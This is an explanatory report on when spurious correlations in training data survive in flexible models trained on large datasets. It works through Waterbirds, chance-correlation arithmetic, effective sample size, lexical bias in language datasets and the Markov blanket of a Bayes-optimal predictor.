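# When do spurious correlations survive training in flexible models with large datasets?

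## What is a spurious correlation, and what is claimed about training?

In statistics, a spurious correlation is an association between two variables when neither causes the other. In machine learning, the concern is usually that a model may learn to predict something from a cue that merely accompanied it in the training data, and then make errors when the cue no longer accompanies it. Some researchers expect this problem to shrink as models and datasets grow. Whether it does depends on where the association came from and how training affects the model's reliance on it.

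One example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake and 5% in front of a forest. The proportions are reversed for landbirds. Of the 4,795 training photographs, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

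The model has to predict the kind of bird, which is called the *target*, or label. A *feature* is any property of the photograph that the model could use to predict the target, such as the shape of the bill or the blue of the water. The bird's body is a *core feature* because its relation to the target holds in every setting of interest. The background is a *spurious feature*, and it becomes a *shortcut* if the trained model relies on it. Photographs in which the background matches the bird are majority examples. The others are minority examples, also called *counterexamples* when the emphasis is on their being evidence against using the background to predict the bird.

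The usual way to train a classifier on such data is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction f(x) is from the label y, and the goal is to find the model f that minimizes the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Neural networks are trained to do this by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss and makes that change. Using the bill and using the lake both lower the average loss, and nothing in that average marks the bill as legitimate and the lake as illegitimate.

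Modern networks are also commonly *overparameterized*, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for models larger than the size at which training error reaches zero. A very large model can rely mainly on the background and still fit the 56 waterbirds on land by memorizing them, whereas a small model that relies only on the background must misclassify them.

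This does no harm while new photographs resemble the old ones. It becomes harmful under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a photograph of ducks in a farmyard has no water for the model to rely on.

### Measuring reliance on the background

Suppose a classifier uses only the background and labels a photograph "waterbird" whenever there is water. It scores 95% on an ordinary test split, which has the same mixture of photographs as the training set. The photographs fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and the classifier scores 100% on two of them and 0% on the other two. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy on any group, here 0%.

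A second classifier ignores the background and recognizes nine in ten birds wherever they are. It scores lower than the first on the ordinary test split, although it is the better choice for the farmyard.

| Classifier | Ordinary test split | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Background only (hypothetical) | 95% | 0% |
| Bird only, right nine times in ten (hypothetical) | 90% | 90% |
| ResNet50 trained by ERM (Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) | 97.3% | 60.0% |

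The last row comes from a real experiment with ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. It made no errors in any group on the training photographs. On new photographs, it was right 97.3% of the time on average and 60.0% of the time on the worst group. A classifier that used only the background would have scored 0% on that group, so the network must have used the bird too, but not enough. The average stays high despite this failure because the rare groups count for so little in it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training photographs, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

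To calculate the average accuracy for an ordinary split, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. They needed the weighting because they had spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds in their test set, to get enough photographs in the rare groups for a reliable estimate. Without the weighting, a background-only classifier would score 50% on that set.

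The second image task uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The target is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. The same kind of network reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses as a measure of reliance on a spurious feature. Someone has to know the feature to define the groups, so the measure misses shortcuts that nobody suspects. A low score can also occur because a group is small or its members are hard to recognize. A better sign of reliance is a gap in accuracy between groups that share a target but differ in the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The Waterbirds dataset suits this comparison well because its makers controlled the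 backgrounds, whereas CelebA uses portraits as they were found.

### Where associations come from

Two variables can become associated in four ways, each represented by a small graph with arrows pointing from cause to effect.

The feature may cause the target, as when smoking is used to predict lung cancer, or the target may cause the feature, as when symptoms are used to predict a disease.

A third variable may cause both the feature and the target (feature ← common cause → target). The textbook example is a barometer, whose mercury drops before a storm because a fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the mercury and also brings the storm. CelebA is plausibly another example. A person's gender influences the shape of their face and, through habits of dyeing and styling, the colour of their hair, so the face helps predict hair colour.

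Selection into the dataset can create an association between unrelated variables (feature → inclusion ← target). Suppose a magazine receives 400 bird photographs, 100 for each combination of rare or common bird and striking or dull scenery, and rejects only the 100 that show a common bird in dull scenery. Of the 300 it prints, every dull photograph shows a rare bird, while only half of the striking ones do. A model trained on the magazine would learn that dull scenery means a rare bird, and it would learn the same from a bigger archive chosen by the same editor. The association in Waterbirds also comes from selection, since the researchers decided which combinations of bird and background to include in the training set and in what proportions.

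The last source is chance, with no arrows. In a small collection of photographs, the waterbirds may happen to face left more often than the landbirds. A *chance association* like this is present in the finite sample but absent from the distribution that produced it, meaning the probabilities with which the same source would keep producing each kind of photograph. How large such associations get depends on the number of examples and the number of features one looks at.

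The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the link between association and causation as a principle, in a book that appeared after his death, in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the exact form. Suppose that A and B occur together more often than independence would allow:

p(A and B) > p(A) · p(B).

Then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the third case, C must raise the probability of each and *screen off* A from B, which means that A and B are independent among the cases where C occurred and also among the cases where it did not.

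In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same evenings because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of evenings, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of evenings (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of evenings (0.17 × 0.17), but they are both ill on 7.3% (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1²). Once we know whether the food was tainted, though, one actor's health doesn't help predict the other's.

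The principle does not cover two of the four sources, chance and selection on a common effect. It leaves out chance because it concerns probabilities, not frequencies in a sample. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, points out that it also leaves out selection. The essay *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* defends a popular version of the principle, in which every correlation is either coincidence or the product of a short causal chain. Its commenters raised selection and series that drift over time as missing cases. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate with no plausible common cause. A large dataset alone may not remove such a correlation. More years of records would not break this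 one, because successive years are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

### Several meanings of "spurious"

Authors disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. On Moneda's account, the statistician Karl Pearson, writing in the 1890s, called a correlation spurious when it was not causation. Udny Yule in 1926 was concerned with flukes that would vanish over a longer record. Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019 meant a correlation that is not expected to hold in future as it did in the past. These definitions can disagree about the same correlation. For example, the moon's phase governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated through a common cause. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) observes that a model could predict the tide fairly well from moonlight. Pearson would have called this correlation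 spurious, but it is not a fluke in Yule's sense, and it has been fairly stable, which counts against calling it spurious in Arjovsky's sense.

Bell and Wang reviewed 200 machine-learning papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers seldom address causation directly. Researchers also call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to generalize to new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does harm. All four reasons can apply to one correlation. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the lungs, and no physician would use it to make a diagnosis. It would also mislead the network at another hospital, which could harm a patient.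 The four reasons do not always apply together. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov et al., 2022) defines spurious features as patterns correlated with the target in the training data but not inherently relevant to the problem, and an irrelevant pattern can still generalize well.

In this report, a feature is spurious if its association with the target in the training data comes from chance, a common cause or selection, and so may not hold elsewhere. By this definition, moonlight is a spurious feature for predicting the tide, and the association fails under cloud or street lamps. A symptom that accompanies a disease in every population of interest counts as a core feature.

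### The claim about training

The optimistic claim is that a flexible learner with enough data will discard features that have no causal path to the target. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) make a practical version of this claim in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to play video games by imitating more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play. Models trained by imitation are prone to *causal confusion*. For instance, a model that learns to drive from recordings may learn to brake when it sees the brake light, because the two occur together, even though braking causes the light to come on. Yue and colleagues report that in their setting, models relied more consistently on causal signals as data and model size increased, and they suggest scaling as one practical remedy. In their abstract, they limit the result from their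 toy problem to "some types of causal reasoning".

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* made a more general argument against the post's position. The commenter reasoned that better models compress their data better and that confused patterns compress poorly, so models should drop these patterns and keep the true causal structure as they grow.

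If "causal path" means a chain of arrows from the feature to the target, the claim is wrong about any competent predictor. Measles causes a rash, not the other way round, yet a good diagnostician uses the rash, and one with a million case records would use it with more confidence than one with ten. In the bird example, the arrow also runs from target to feature, because being a pelican gives a bird its bill. A learner that kept only the causes of the target would discard the bird's body along with the lake. Moneda makes the general point that non-causal paths are a problem when estimating the effect of an intervention but a useful source of signal when the only goal is prediction.

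The words could also mean any open connection in the causal graph, whichever way the arrows point. A path is a sequence of variables joined by arrows, and it is closed if two arrows converge on some variable along it, unless the dataset was selected on that variable or on one of its effects. Under the Causal Markov Condition, the modern successor to Reichenbach's principle, two variables with no open path between them are independent. With unlimited data their correlation is zero, and the feature by itself carries no information about the target. On this reading the claim is nearly a truism, but not quite, because an independent feature can still help a model interpret another. For example, the lighting of a photograph is unrelated to the species, but it affects how the plumage looks, so a model that takes account of it will read the plumage better. The claim also doesn't rule out a model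 relying on the lake in the Waterbirds data, because selection has opened a path between background and bird, just as gender opens one between face and hair in CelebA.

The claim is true and useful only if three things hold. First, chance associations must fade as the dataset grows. Second, the *Bayes-optimal predictor*, which has the lowest expected loss on the distribution the training data came from, must not rely on the non-causal features whose associations remain. Third, gradient descent must reach that predictor.

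The answer depends on all three steps, and the consequences of failure differ at each. If the correlation is due to chance, a larger sample from the same source is a sensible remedy. If the ideal predictor itself uses the background, a larger sample will only estimate the background's predictive value more precisely, so the remedy has to be different data or a different objective. The third step can fail even when the first two hold because, as Bell and Wang note, infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly and developers have limited control over which one the optimization finds. The bird classifier with 60% accuracy on its worst group classified every training photograph correctly, which a network could have done either by recognizing the bird or by using the water and memorizing the exceptions.

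## How large are chance correlations, and how fast does more data remove them?

A feature that has nothing to do with the target will still correlate with it slightly in any finite sample. To see how much, rescale the feature x and the target y so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The sample correlation is then close to the average of their products:

r ≈ (1/n) Σ xᵢyᵢ.

Since x and y are independent, each product xy has mean 0 and variance 1, and averaging n independent products divides the variance by n. So the sample correlation r has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.032 for a thousand examples and 0.001 for a million.

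A learner has many features available, though, and the trouble comes from whichever one happens to fit best. Except in small samples, r√n behaves like a standard normal variable, and the probability that such a variable exceeds t in absolute size falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among p unrelated features, about p·e^(−t²/2) will exceed t. This number drops to one at t = √(2 ln p), so the largest chance correlation is about

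√(2 ln p / n).

| Unrelated features | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard deviation) | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (largest) | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 1 million (largest) | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| 1 billion (largest) | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

The number of features has little effect on the largest chance correlation, which depends only on the logarithm of that number. If the dataset grew from a thousand examples to a million, the number of unrelated features would have to grow from 10,000 to 10^4000 to keep the largest chance correlation at 0.14. The optimistic claim that chance associations fade is therefore right for a single feature that occurs throughout the dataset.

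### Combinations of features

A flexible model faces a very large p because it can build new features out of its inputs. A vocabulary of 28,000 words yields about 392 million pairs. By the formula, searching pairs instead of single words raises the largest chance correlation by only 39%, but a model can also add many features together, which has a larger effect.

*Are Discoveries Spurious* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives how strongly the best weighted sum of s features, chosen from p, correlates with a target unrelated to all of them. The theorem assumes n independent examples and distributions without heavy tails. If the features are also uncorrelated with one another, and s and p do not grow too fast with n, then n times the squared correlation behaves like the sum of the s largest among p squared normal variables. Setting s = 1 gives the formula above. The chance correlation grows roughly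 as √s, so it is about twice as large for the best four features together as for the best one.

An earlier simulation by Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, shows how large chance correlations can be in a small sample. They drew 60 observations of up to 6,400 independent variables and looked for the four that together best predicted the first. The prediction was so close that, if the first variable were a gene responsible for a disease, an analyst could not have distinguished it from four irrelevant genes.

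The same difficulty arises in real data. Fan, Shao and Zhou used 47,292 gene measurements from each of 90 people to predict the activity of another gene. A standard selection method picked 25 of these measurements, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. By the formula, the best unrelated feature alone would reach about 0.49. Fan, Shao and Zhou therefore argue that 0.92 should be compared with the best fit that 25 features chosen from the same pool could achieve on pure noise.

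If s grows in proportion to n, the combined chance correlation may not shrink at all. An overparameterized model is the extreme case, since it can fit even random labels exactly. Its predictions may therefore still depend on chance correlations, even though each one fades as the data grows.

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) prove that very large databases must contain arbitrary correlations. These correlations come from the size of the data and appear even in randomly generated databases, which seems to contradict the idea that chance correlations fade with more data. *Big Data* (2018) restates this result as a claim that false correlations grow much faster than true ones as the dataset grows.

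Calude and Longo rely partly on Ramsey theory, the mathematics of patterns that any sufficiently large structure must contain. For example, in any row of nine coins, three equally spaced coins show the same face. Theorems of this kind guarantee that a pattern exists but don't specify where, and the pattern may involve only a small part of the data. The correlation between a given feature and the target, measured over all examples, can therefore still fall as 1/√n. But someone who searches a growing database for regularities of any kind will keep finding them.

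### Rare features

A rare feature can predict the label perfectly wherever it occurs and still have a tiny correlation with the label over the whole dataset. Suppose a phrase occurs in only ten of a million documents, and all ten have the same label. If the two labels are equally common, the correlation is √(10/1,000,000), or about 0.003, which is below the largest chance correlation the formula predicts for 10,000 unrelated features. For such a feature, what matters is the number of times it occurs, k, and not the size of the dataset.

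If two labels are equally likely, the probability that a feature unrelated to the target appears with the same label all k times it occurs is 2 × (1/2)^k. For k = 10 this is 1/512, so a million such features would yield about 1,950 perfect predictors by chance. The expected number falls below one at 21 occurrences for a million features and at 31 for a billion.

More data helps with any particular phrase. If the corpus doubles and our 1,950 phrases each occur ten more times, only about two of them will still be perfect predictors. But the larger corpus also contains new names, misspellings and turns of phrase, and phrases that used to occur five times now occur ten times. Chance associations therefore persist, but in rarer features. They reduce average accuracy only slightly, because each one affects few documents, but they can do more harm under distribution shift. A product name that appeared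 ten times in the training data, always in complaints, may appear in half of all messages a year later.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) simulates what a model learns from so few occurrences. The researchers fitted a linear model with 10,000 features to 1,000 noisy examples until the training loss was near zero. The most frequent of the rare features appeared about ten times, and many appeared once. In most settings, the model's error on the rare features was roughly proportional to the label noise. The error was smaller for features that appeared more often. When a feature appears only once, the model can't average out the noise in that example, so it attributes the noise to the feature.

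Image classes with few training photographs pose a similar problem. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that when examples are scarce, shortcuts can dominate class activation maps, which mark the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. Chance could produce this effect, since any background shared by all five photographs of a class predicts the class perfectly among those five. However, some of these backgrounds may reflect where the photographed animals live or how people photograph them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

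### When a million examples count as a thousand

These calculations all assume that the examples are independent. Copying every photograph in a dataset ten times raises n tenfold but leaves every chance correlation unchanged. The n in the formula should therefore be the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would produce chance correlations of the same size.

Suppose the examples come in clusters of m, such as frames from one video or pages from one website. Let ρₓ be the correlation between the feature's values in two members of a cluster, and ρᵧ the same for the target. The variance of the average product then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵧ, so

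n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵧ).

Suppose a dataset has a million frames from 1,000 video clips, each showing one bird against one background. Both within-clip correlations are 1, so the effective sample size is 1,000 and the largest chance correlation among 10,000 background features is again 0.14. If both correlations were 0.5, the effective sample size would be about 4,000. For a feature that varies independently from frame to frame, it is the full million. The effective size of a dataset therefore depends on the feature. 100,000 X-rays from three hospitals amount to only three observations of anything that differs only between hospitals.

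Records in time order, like those of Venetian sea levels, have a similar problem. If successive values have a correlation of a in the feature and b in the target, and both correlations decay geometrically as the interval grows, the effective sample size is about n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab). With a = b = 0.99, chance correlations in 10,000 daily records are about as large as in 100 independent ones. The sample correlation between two independent random walks, which drift without returning to any average, does not shrink toward zero however long the record is.

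### Planting a coincidence in the training images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks learn a coincidental pattern from a handful of examples. They used three standard datasets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects), each with 50,000 or 60,000 training examples in ten classes. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in the corner or a faint layer of random noise, to a few training images of one class. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by at least 0.1.

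With the strongest noise pattern, three altered images were enough to raise this count significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class tested. In some cases, a single altered image out of 60,000 had a significant effect. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small ones in a corner. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

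They then tried natural backgrounds, using photographs that each show an object in a context, such as autumn or water. In each trial they removed every training image with one context, then added back a few images of a single class in that context. They counted how often the network misclassified test images of other objects in that context as the added class. Ten added images had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

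The researchers chose these patterns deliberately, but the same patterns would have the same effect on the network if they had arisen by chance. If a pattern appears in three random images from ten equally common classes, the probability that all three belong to the same class is 1/100. A pattern that appears in a single image is always limited to one class. Yang and colleagues also cite a face classifier, studied by Leino and Fredrikson, whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

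These experiments predate today's largest models, and they show that rare patterns have an effect, but not that the effect is large in natural images. Penalizing large weights reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the memorization of minority examples to a small set of neurons.

### Single words in language datasets

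Language offers a natural supply of features to count. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), each example consists of two sentences, and the label records whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that no single word should reveal the label of such an example, so each label should accompany each word a third of the time. For a word that occurs n times and has a given label in a proportion p̂ of those occurrences, they computed

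z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), with p₀ = 1/3.

This is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected proportions. Because they tested 28,000 words, they divided the permitted false-alarm rate of 1% by 28,000, which puts the threshold at about five standard deviations. A word with 10,000 occurrences passes if it appears with one label 36% of the time, while a word with ten occurrences cannot pass even if it always appears with the same label.

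The test therefore excludes the rare-word coincidences described above, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the words that pass. Gardner and colleagues found very many such words, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". The extreme case is "nobody", which appears in 2,368 training examples labeled "contradiction" and 13 with other labels (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*).

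Gardner and colleagues tested whether models had learned these associations by giving one-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with that label to the 50 least associated. The label's average predicted probability differed between the two groups by 14.7 percentage points for implication, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neither. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points with a different model. One-word inputs are unnatural, and the models might treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

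Serrano and colleagues avoided this weakness by using real test examples. They compared accuracy on examples where a word had its usual label with accuracy on those where it had an unusual one. For models trained on SNLI and on a collection of duplicate questions, a gap this large would arise by chance with probability at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. A third dataset, with weaker associations, gave mixed results.

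Serrano and colleagues also tried to balance the data by giving more weight to examples with unusual labels, for thousands of words at once. The bias in the models shrank but remained strong. One explanation they consider is that the extra weight does not add variety to the few unusual examples. If the weights made all three labels equally common among the 2,381 examples with "nobody", and were equal within each label, those examples would have an effective size of only about 29 by the usual formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw². They also found that balancing the single words strengthened some associations between pairs of words and labels, which a large model can learn instead.

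Collecting more data from the same source would not remove these associations either. Gardner and colleagues model a dataset whose writers reject a fraction r of the examples in which a certain word appears with one of two labels. Among the remaining examples with that word, the other label has probability 1/(2 − r), whatever the size of the dataset. If r = 0.1, this probability is 0.526 instead of 0.5, and a test with a threshold of five standard deviations would need about 9,000 occurrences of the word to detect this difference. More associations of this kind therefore become detectable as the dataset grows, even though chance correlations shrink.

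### "Everything is correlated"

Weak correlations in a large dataset are therefore not always due to chance. In a million independent examples, a correlation of 0.02 is twenty standard deviations from zero, and would not arise by chance even among a billion features of ordinary frequency.

Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Paul Meehl used the name "crud factor" for the weak but real correlations between almost all variables in observational data. Meehl (1990) described a paradox that results from them. A physicist's theory predicts a definite value, so a larger sample tests it more severely. A psychologist's theory often predicts only that two groups will differ, and since most groups differ a little, a larger sample makes the theory easier to confirm. *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* speculates that such correlations are so common because indirect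 connections between variables, including shared causes, far outnumber direct ones in a dense causal graph.

*The piranha problem* (2021) proves that many variables cannot all correlate substantially with one outcome unless they also correlate highly with one another. If features are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the target add up to at most 1, so at most 100 features can have a correlation of 0.1, and at most 10,000 can have a correlation of 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 is smaller than the sampling noise of 0.032 at n = 1,000, but ten times the noise at n = 1,000,000.

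Shuffling the data can show whether a set of weak correlations exceeds what chance would produce. Fan, Han and Liu did this with tissue samples from 148 prostate cancer patients. They predicted the activity of one gene from 12,718 others and measured how the prediction errors correlated with those other genes. They then shuffled the samples to break any real connection and repeated the calculation. The original data contained more large correlations than the shuffled data, so chance alone could not explain them. They distinguish such real but unintended correlations from those that arise by chance.

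*The Crud Factor*, an online explainer with an interactive model, estimates when more data stops helping. If the real background correlations in a field have a typical size σ, sampling noise dominates up to about n = 1/σ² + 3 examples. That is 103 examples for σ = 0.1 and about 10,000 for σ = 0.01. Beyond this point, more data mostly measures the background correlations more precisely. If a direct causal link is the same size as the background correlations, even the best rule that uses only the strength of the association would misclassify it 31% of the time. Randomization can do better because it changes how the data arise. For example, assigning image backgrounds to birds at random would break the association between them.

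## Which non-causal features would a perfect learner keep with unlimited data?

Unlimited data would remove the chance correlations, but the associations that come from common causes and selection would remain. Whether a perfect learner would use them has an exact answer. Suppose the learner minimizes the log loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct label a probability of p. The lowest expected loss comes from giving each label its true probability given the whole input. If s is one feature and r is everything else in the input, this Bayes-optimal predictor ignores s exactly when

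p(y | s, r) = p(y | r)

for all combinations of s and r that occur. In other words, it uses a feature whenever the target still depends on it once all the other inputs are known. The condition doesn't mention causes. A feature with no influence on the target still lowers the loss if it carries information that the rest of the input lacks.

Whether a perfect learner keeps a feature depends partly on the loss. If only accuracy counts, a feature that raises the most probable label's probability from 60% to 90% is useless, because the prediction stays the same. But that feature lowers the log loss, which most neural classifiers minimize.

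### The Markov blanket

A causal graph shows which features meet this condition. The *Markov blanket* of a target is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting it. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) explains that the blanket consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. This holds if the graph has no hidden common causes and the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) quotes a theorem by Statnikov and colleagues that a set of variables is an optimal predictor if and only if it is a Markov blanket. The theorem assumes that the learner can approximate any conditional distribution and that the performance measure is highest only when the learner gets that distribution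 right.

The other causes of an effect belong in the blanket because they change how strongly the effect indicates the label. Suppose 10% of patients have measles and 20% have an allergy, independently of each other, and a rash appears only when a patient has at least one of the two, and always then. Among patients with a rash, 36% have measles. If a patient with a rash has the allergy, the probability of measles drops to 10%, because the allergy already explains the rash. If the patient doesn't have the allergy, they must have measles. The allergy neither causes measles nor results from it, but knowing about it improves the diagnosis. The lighting of a bird photograph belongs in the blanket for the same reason.

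A perfect learner therefore keeps some non-causal features even when no variables are hidden. It drops a feature whose only connection to the target is a common cause that the input also contains. Suppose the task is to predict whether the leading man in Reichenbach's theatre troupe is ill tonight. If the input records the common cause, whether the food was tainted, then the leading lady's health is redundant. Without that record, her health is useful because his probability of illness is 43% when she is ill and 12% when she is well.

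The leading lady's health still helps predict the leading man's when the learner has only an inaccurate record of the cause. Suppose an inspector reports on the food each evening and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the food is tainted. After a report that the food is tainted, the leading man is ill with probability 72% if the leading lady is ill and 23% if she is well. The probabilities differ because her health is evidence about whether the inspector was right.

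Hidden common causes can make the blanket much larger. According to *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2024), it then also includes every variable linked to the target, or to one of its effects, through a chain of hidden common causes, along with the direct causes of all those variables. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) defines *causal sufficiency* as the assumption that any common cause of two or more variables is itself among the variables, so that none is hidden. Collections of photographs or web pages can hardly satisfy this assumption, because the pixels of a photograph don't record where the photographer lives, and a web page rarely records what its writer had been reading.

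Selection brings features into the blanket in the same way as the allergy. In the magazine example, the bird and the scenery both affect whether the editor prints a photograph. Every photograph in the magazine was printed, so anyone who trains a model on them has observed this effect, and the scenery is another cause of it. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) defines the blanket in a way that allows for both hidden variables and selection.

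A target can also have more than one minimal Markov blanket. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* studies this problem in genetics, where different sets of gene measurements may predict a disease equally well. Something similar would happen if every waterbird in a dataset were on water and every landbird on land. Either the bird or the background would be enough to predict the label, and even unlimited data from that source would give no reason to prefer one over the other. The optimal predictor would be undefined for a duck in a farmyard, since such photographs would have probability zero.

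### A worked example

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background matches the label in 90% of photographs. The visible part of the bird is a core feature, but the birds are small and blurry, so it indicates the right label only 80% of the time. Suppose also that the two features' errors are independent given the label.

When both features indicate a waterbird, the odds in favour of a waterbird are 0.9 × 0.8 to 0.1 × 0.2, or 36 to 1. When the background indicates a waterbird but the bird looks like a landbird, the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4. The optimal predictor therefore always follows the background, and its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of the background alone. The bird's appearance only affects the predictor's confidence, which is 97% when the features agree and 69% when they disagree.

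Now suppose the background's agreement with the label drops to 10%. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the same reversal in an experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The table compares the optimal predictor with two simpler ones. Always answering 50% would give a log loss of 0.69.

| Predictor | Accuracy at 90% agreement | Accuracy at 10% agreement | Log loss at 90% agreement | Log loss at 10% agreement |
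|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Background only | 90% | 10% | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| Optimal for training data (both) | 90% | 10% | 0.25 | 1.51 |

More photographs from the same source would not help, because they would only confirm the 9 to 4 odds. The predictor is already optimal for its training distribution. It also does better than the bird-only predictor under a mild shift, as long as the background agrees with the label more than 80% of the time, because its accuracy equals that rate of agreement.

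The logarithm of the odds shows how the balance changes with a better core feature. If the core feature agrees with the label at rate c and the background at rate b, then

log-odds of waterbird = ± ln(c/(1 − c)) ± ln(b/(1 − b)),

where each sign is plus if that feature indicates a waterbird and minus if it indicates a landbird. At c = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the two terms have sizes 1.39 and 2.20. Improving the core feature increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

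With sharper photographs and c = 0.95, the first term is 2.94 and the predictor follows the bird whenever the two features disagree. Its accuracy is then 95% whatever happens to the background, but the background still affects its confidence, which is 99% when the features agree and 68% when they don't. If the background's agreement then drops to 10%, overall accuracy doesn't change, but the predictor is right 68% of the time when it is 99% confident and 99% of the time when it is 68% confident. A hospital that used such a predictor and sent only low-confidence cases to a physician would be sending the cases the predictor was more likely to get right.

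With a perfect core feature, the first term is infinite, so the background can't change the decision or the confidence. A richer input can approach this case by combining several imperfect cues. For example, if the bill and the feet each agree with the label 80% of the time and err independently, together they outweigh a contrary background by 16 to 9.

### Core features that contain all the information

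Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) draw a more general version of this distinction in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call features invariant when the expected label given those features is the same in every environment, meaning every setting the data may come from. Invariant features correspond to the core features here. They are *fully informative* if, given them, the label is independent of the rest of the input, and *partially informative* otherwise. The Bayes-optimal predictor can ignore the background if the core features are fully informative, but must use it if it supplies some of the information they lack.

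Fully informative features don't have to predict the label perfectly. In one of the models that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, each label flips at random with a fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, the best possible accuracy is 95%, and the background can't raise it because it has no connection to the flips. In the worked example with c = 0.95, the core feature is also wrong 5% of the time, but the background does help, because it agrees with the recorded label independently of the core feature's errors and so helps detect them. The core feature's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether a perfect learner would keep a spurious feature.

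Two versions of a standard test illustrate the distinction. Both use images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour predicts the label in training but not in testing. In the first version, the researchers corrupt some labels at random, then choose colours to match the corrupted labels, so the colour carries information about the label that the digit's shape lacks. In the second, the colour adds no information about the label beyond what the shape provides. Ahuja and colleagues tested *invariant risk minimization*, a training method that looks for features from which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. It improved on ERM by 50% in the first version and did no better than ERM in the second.

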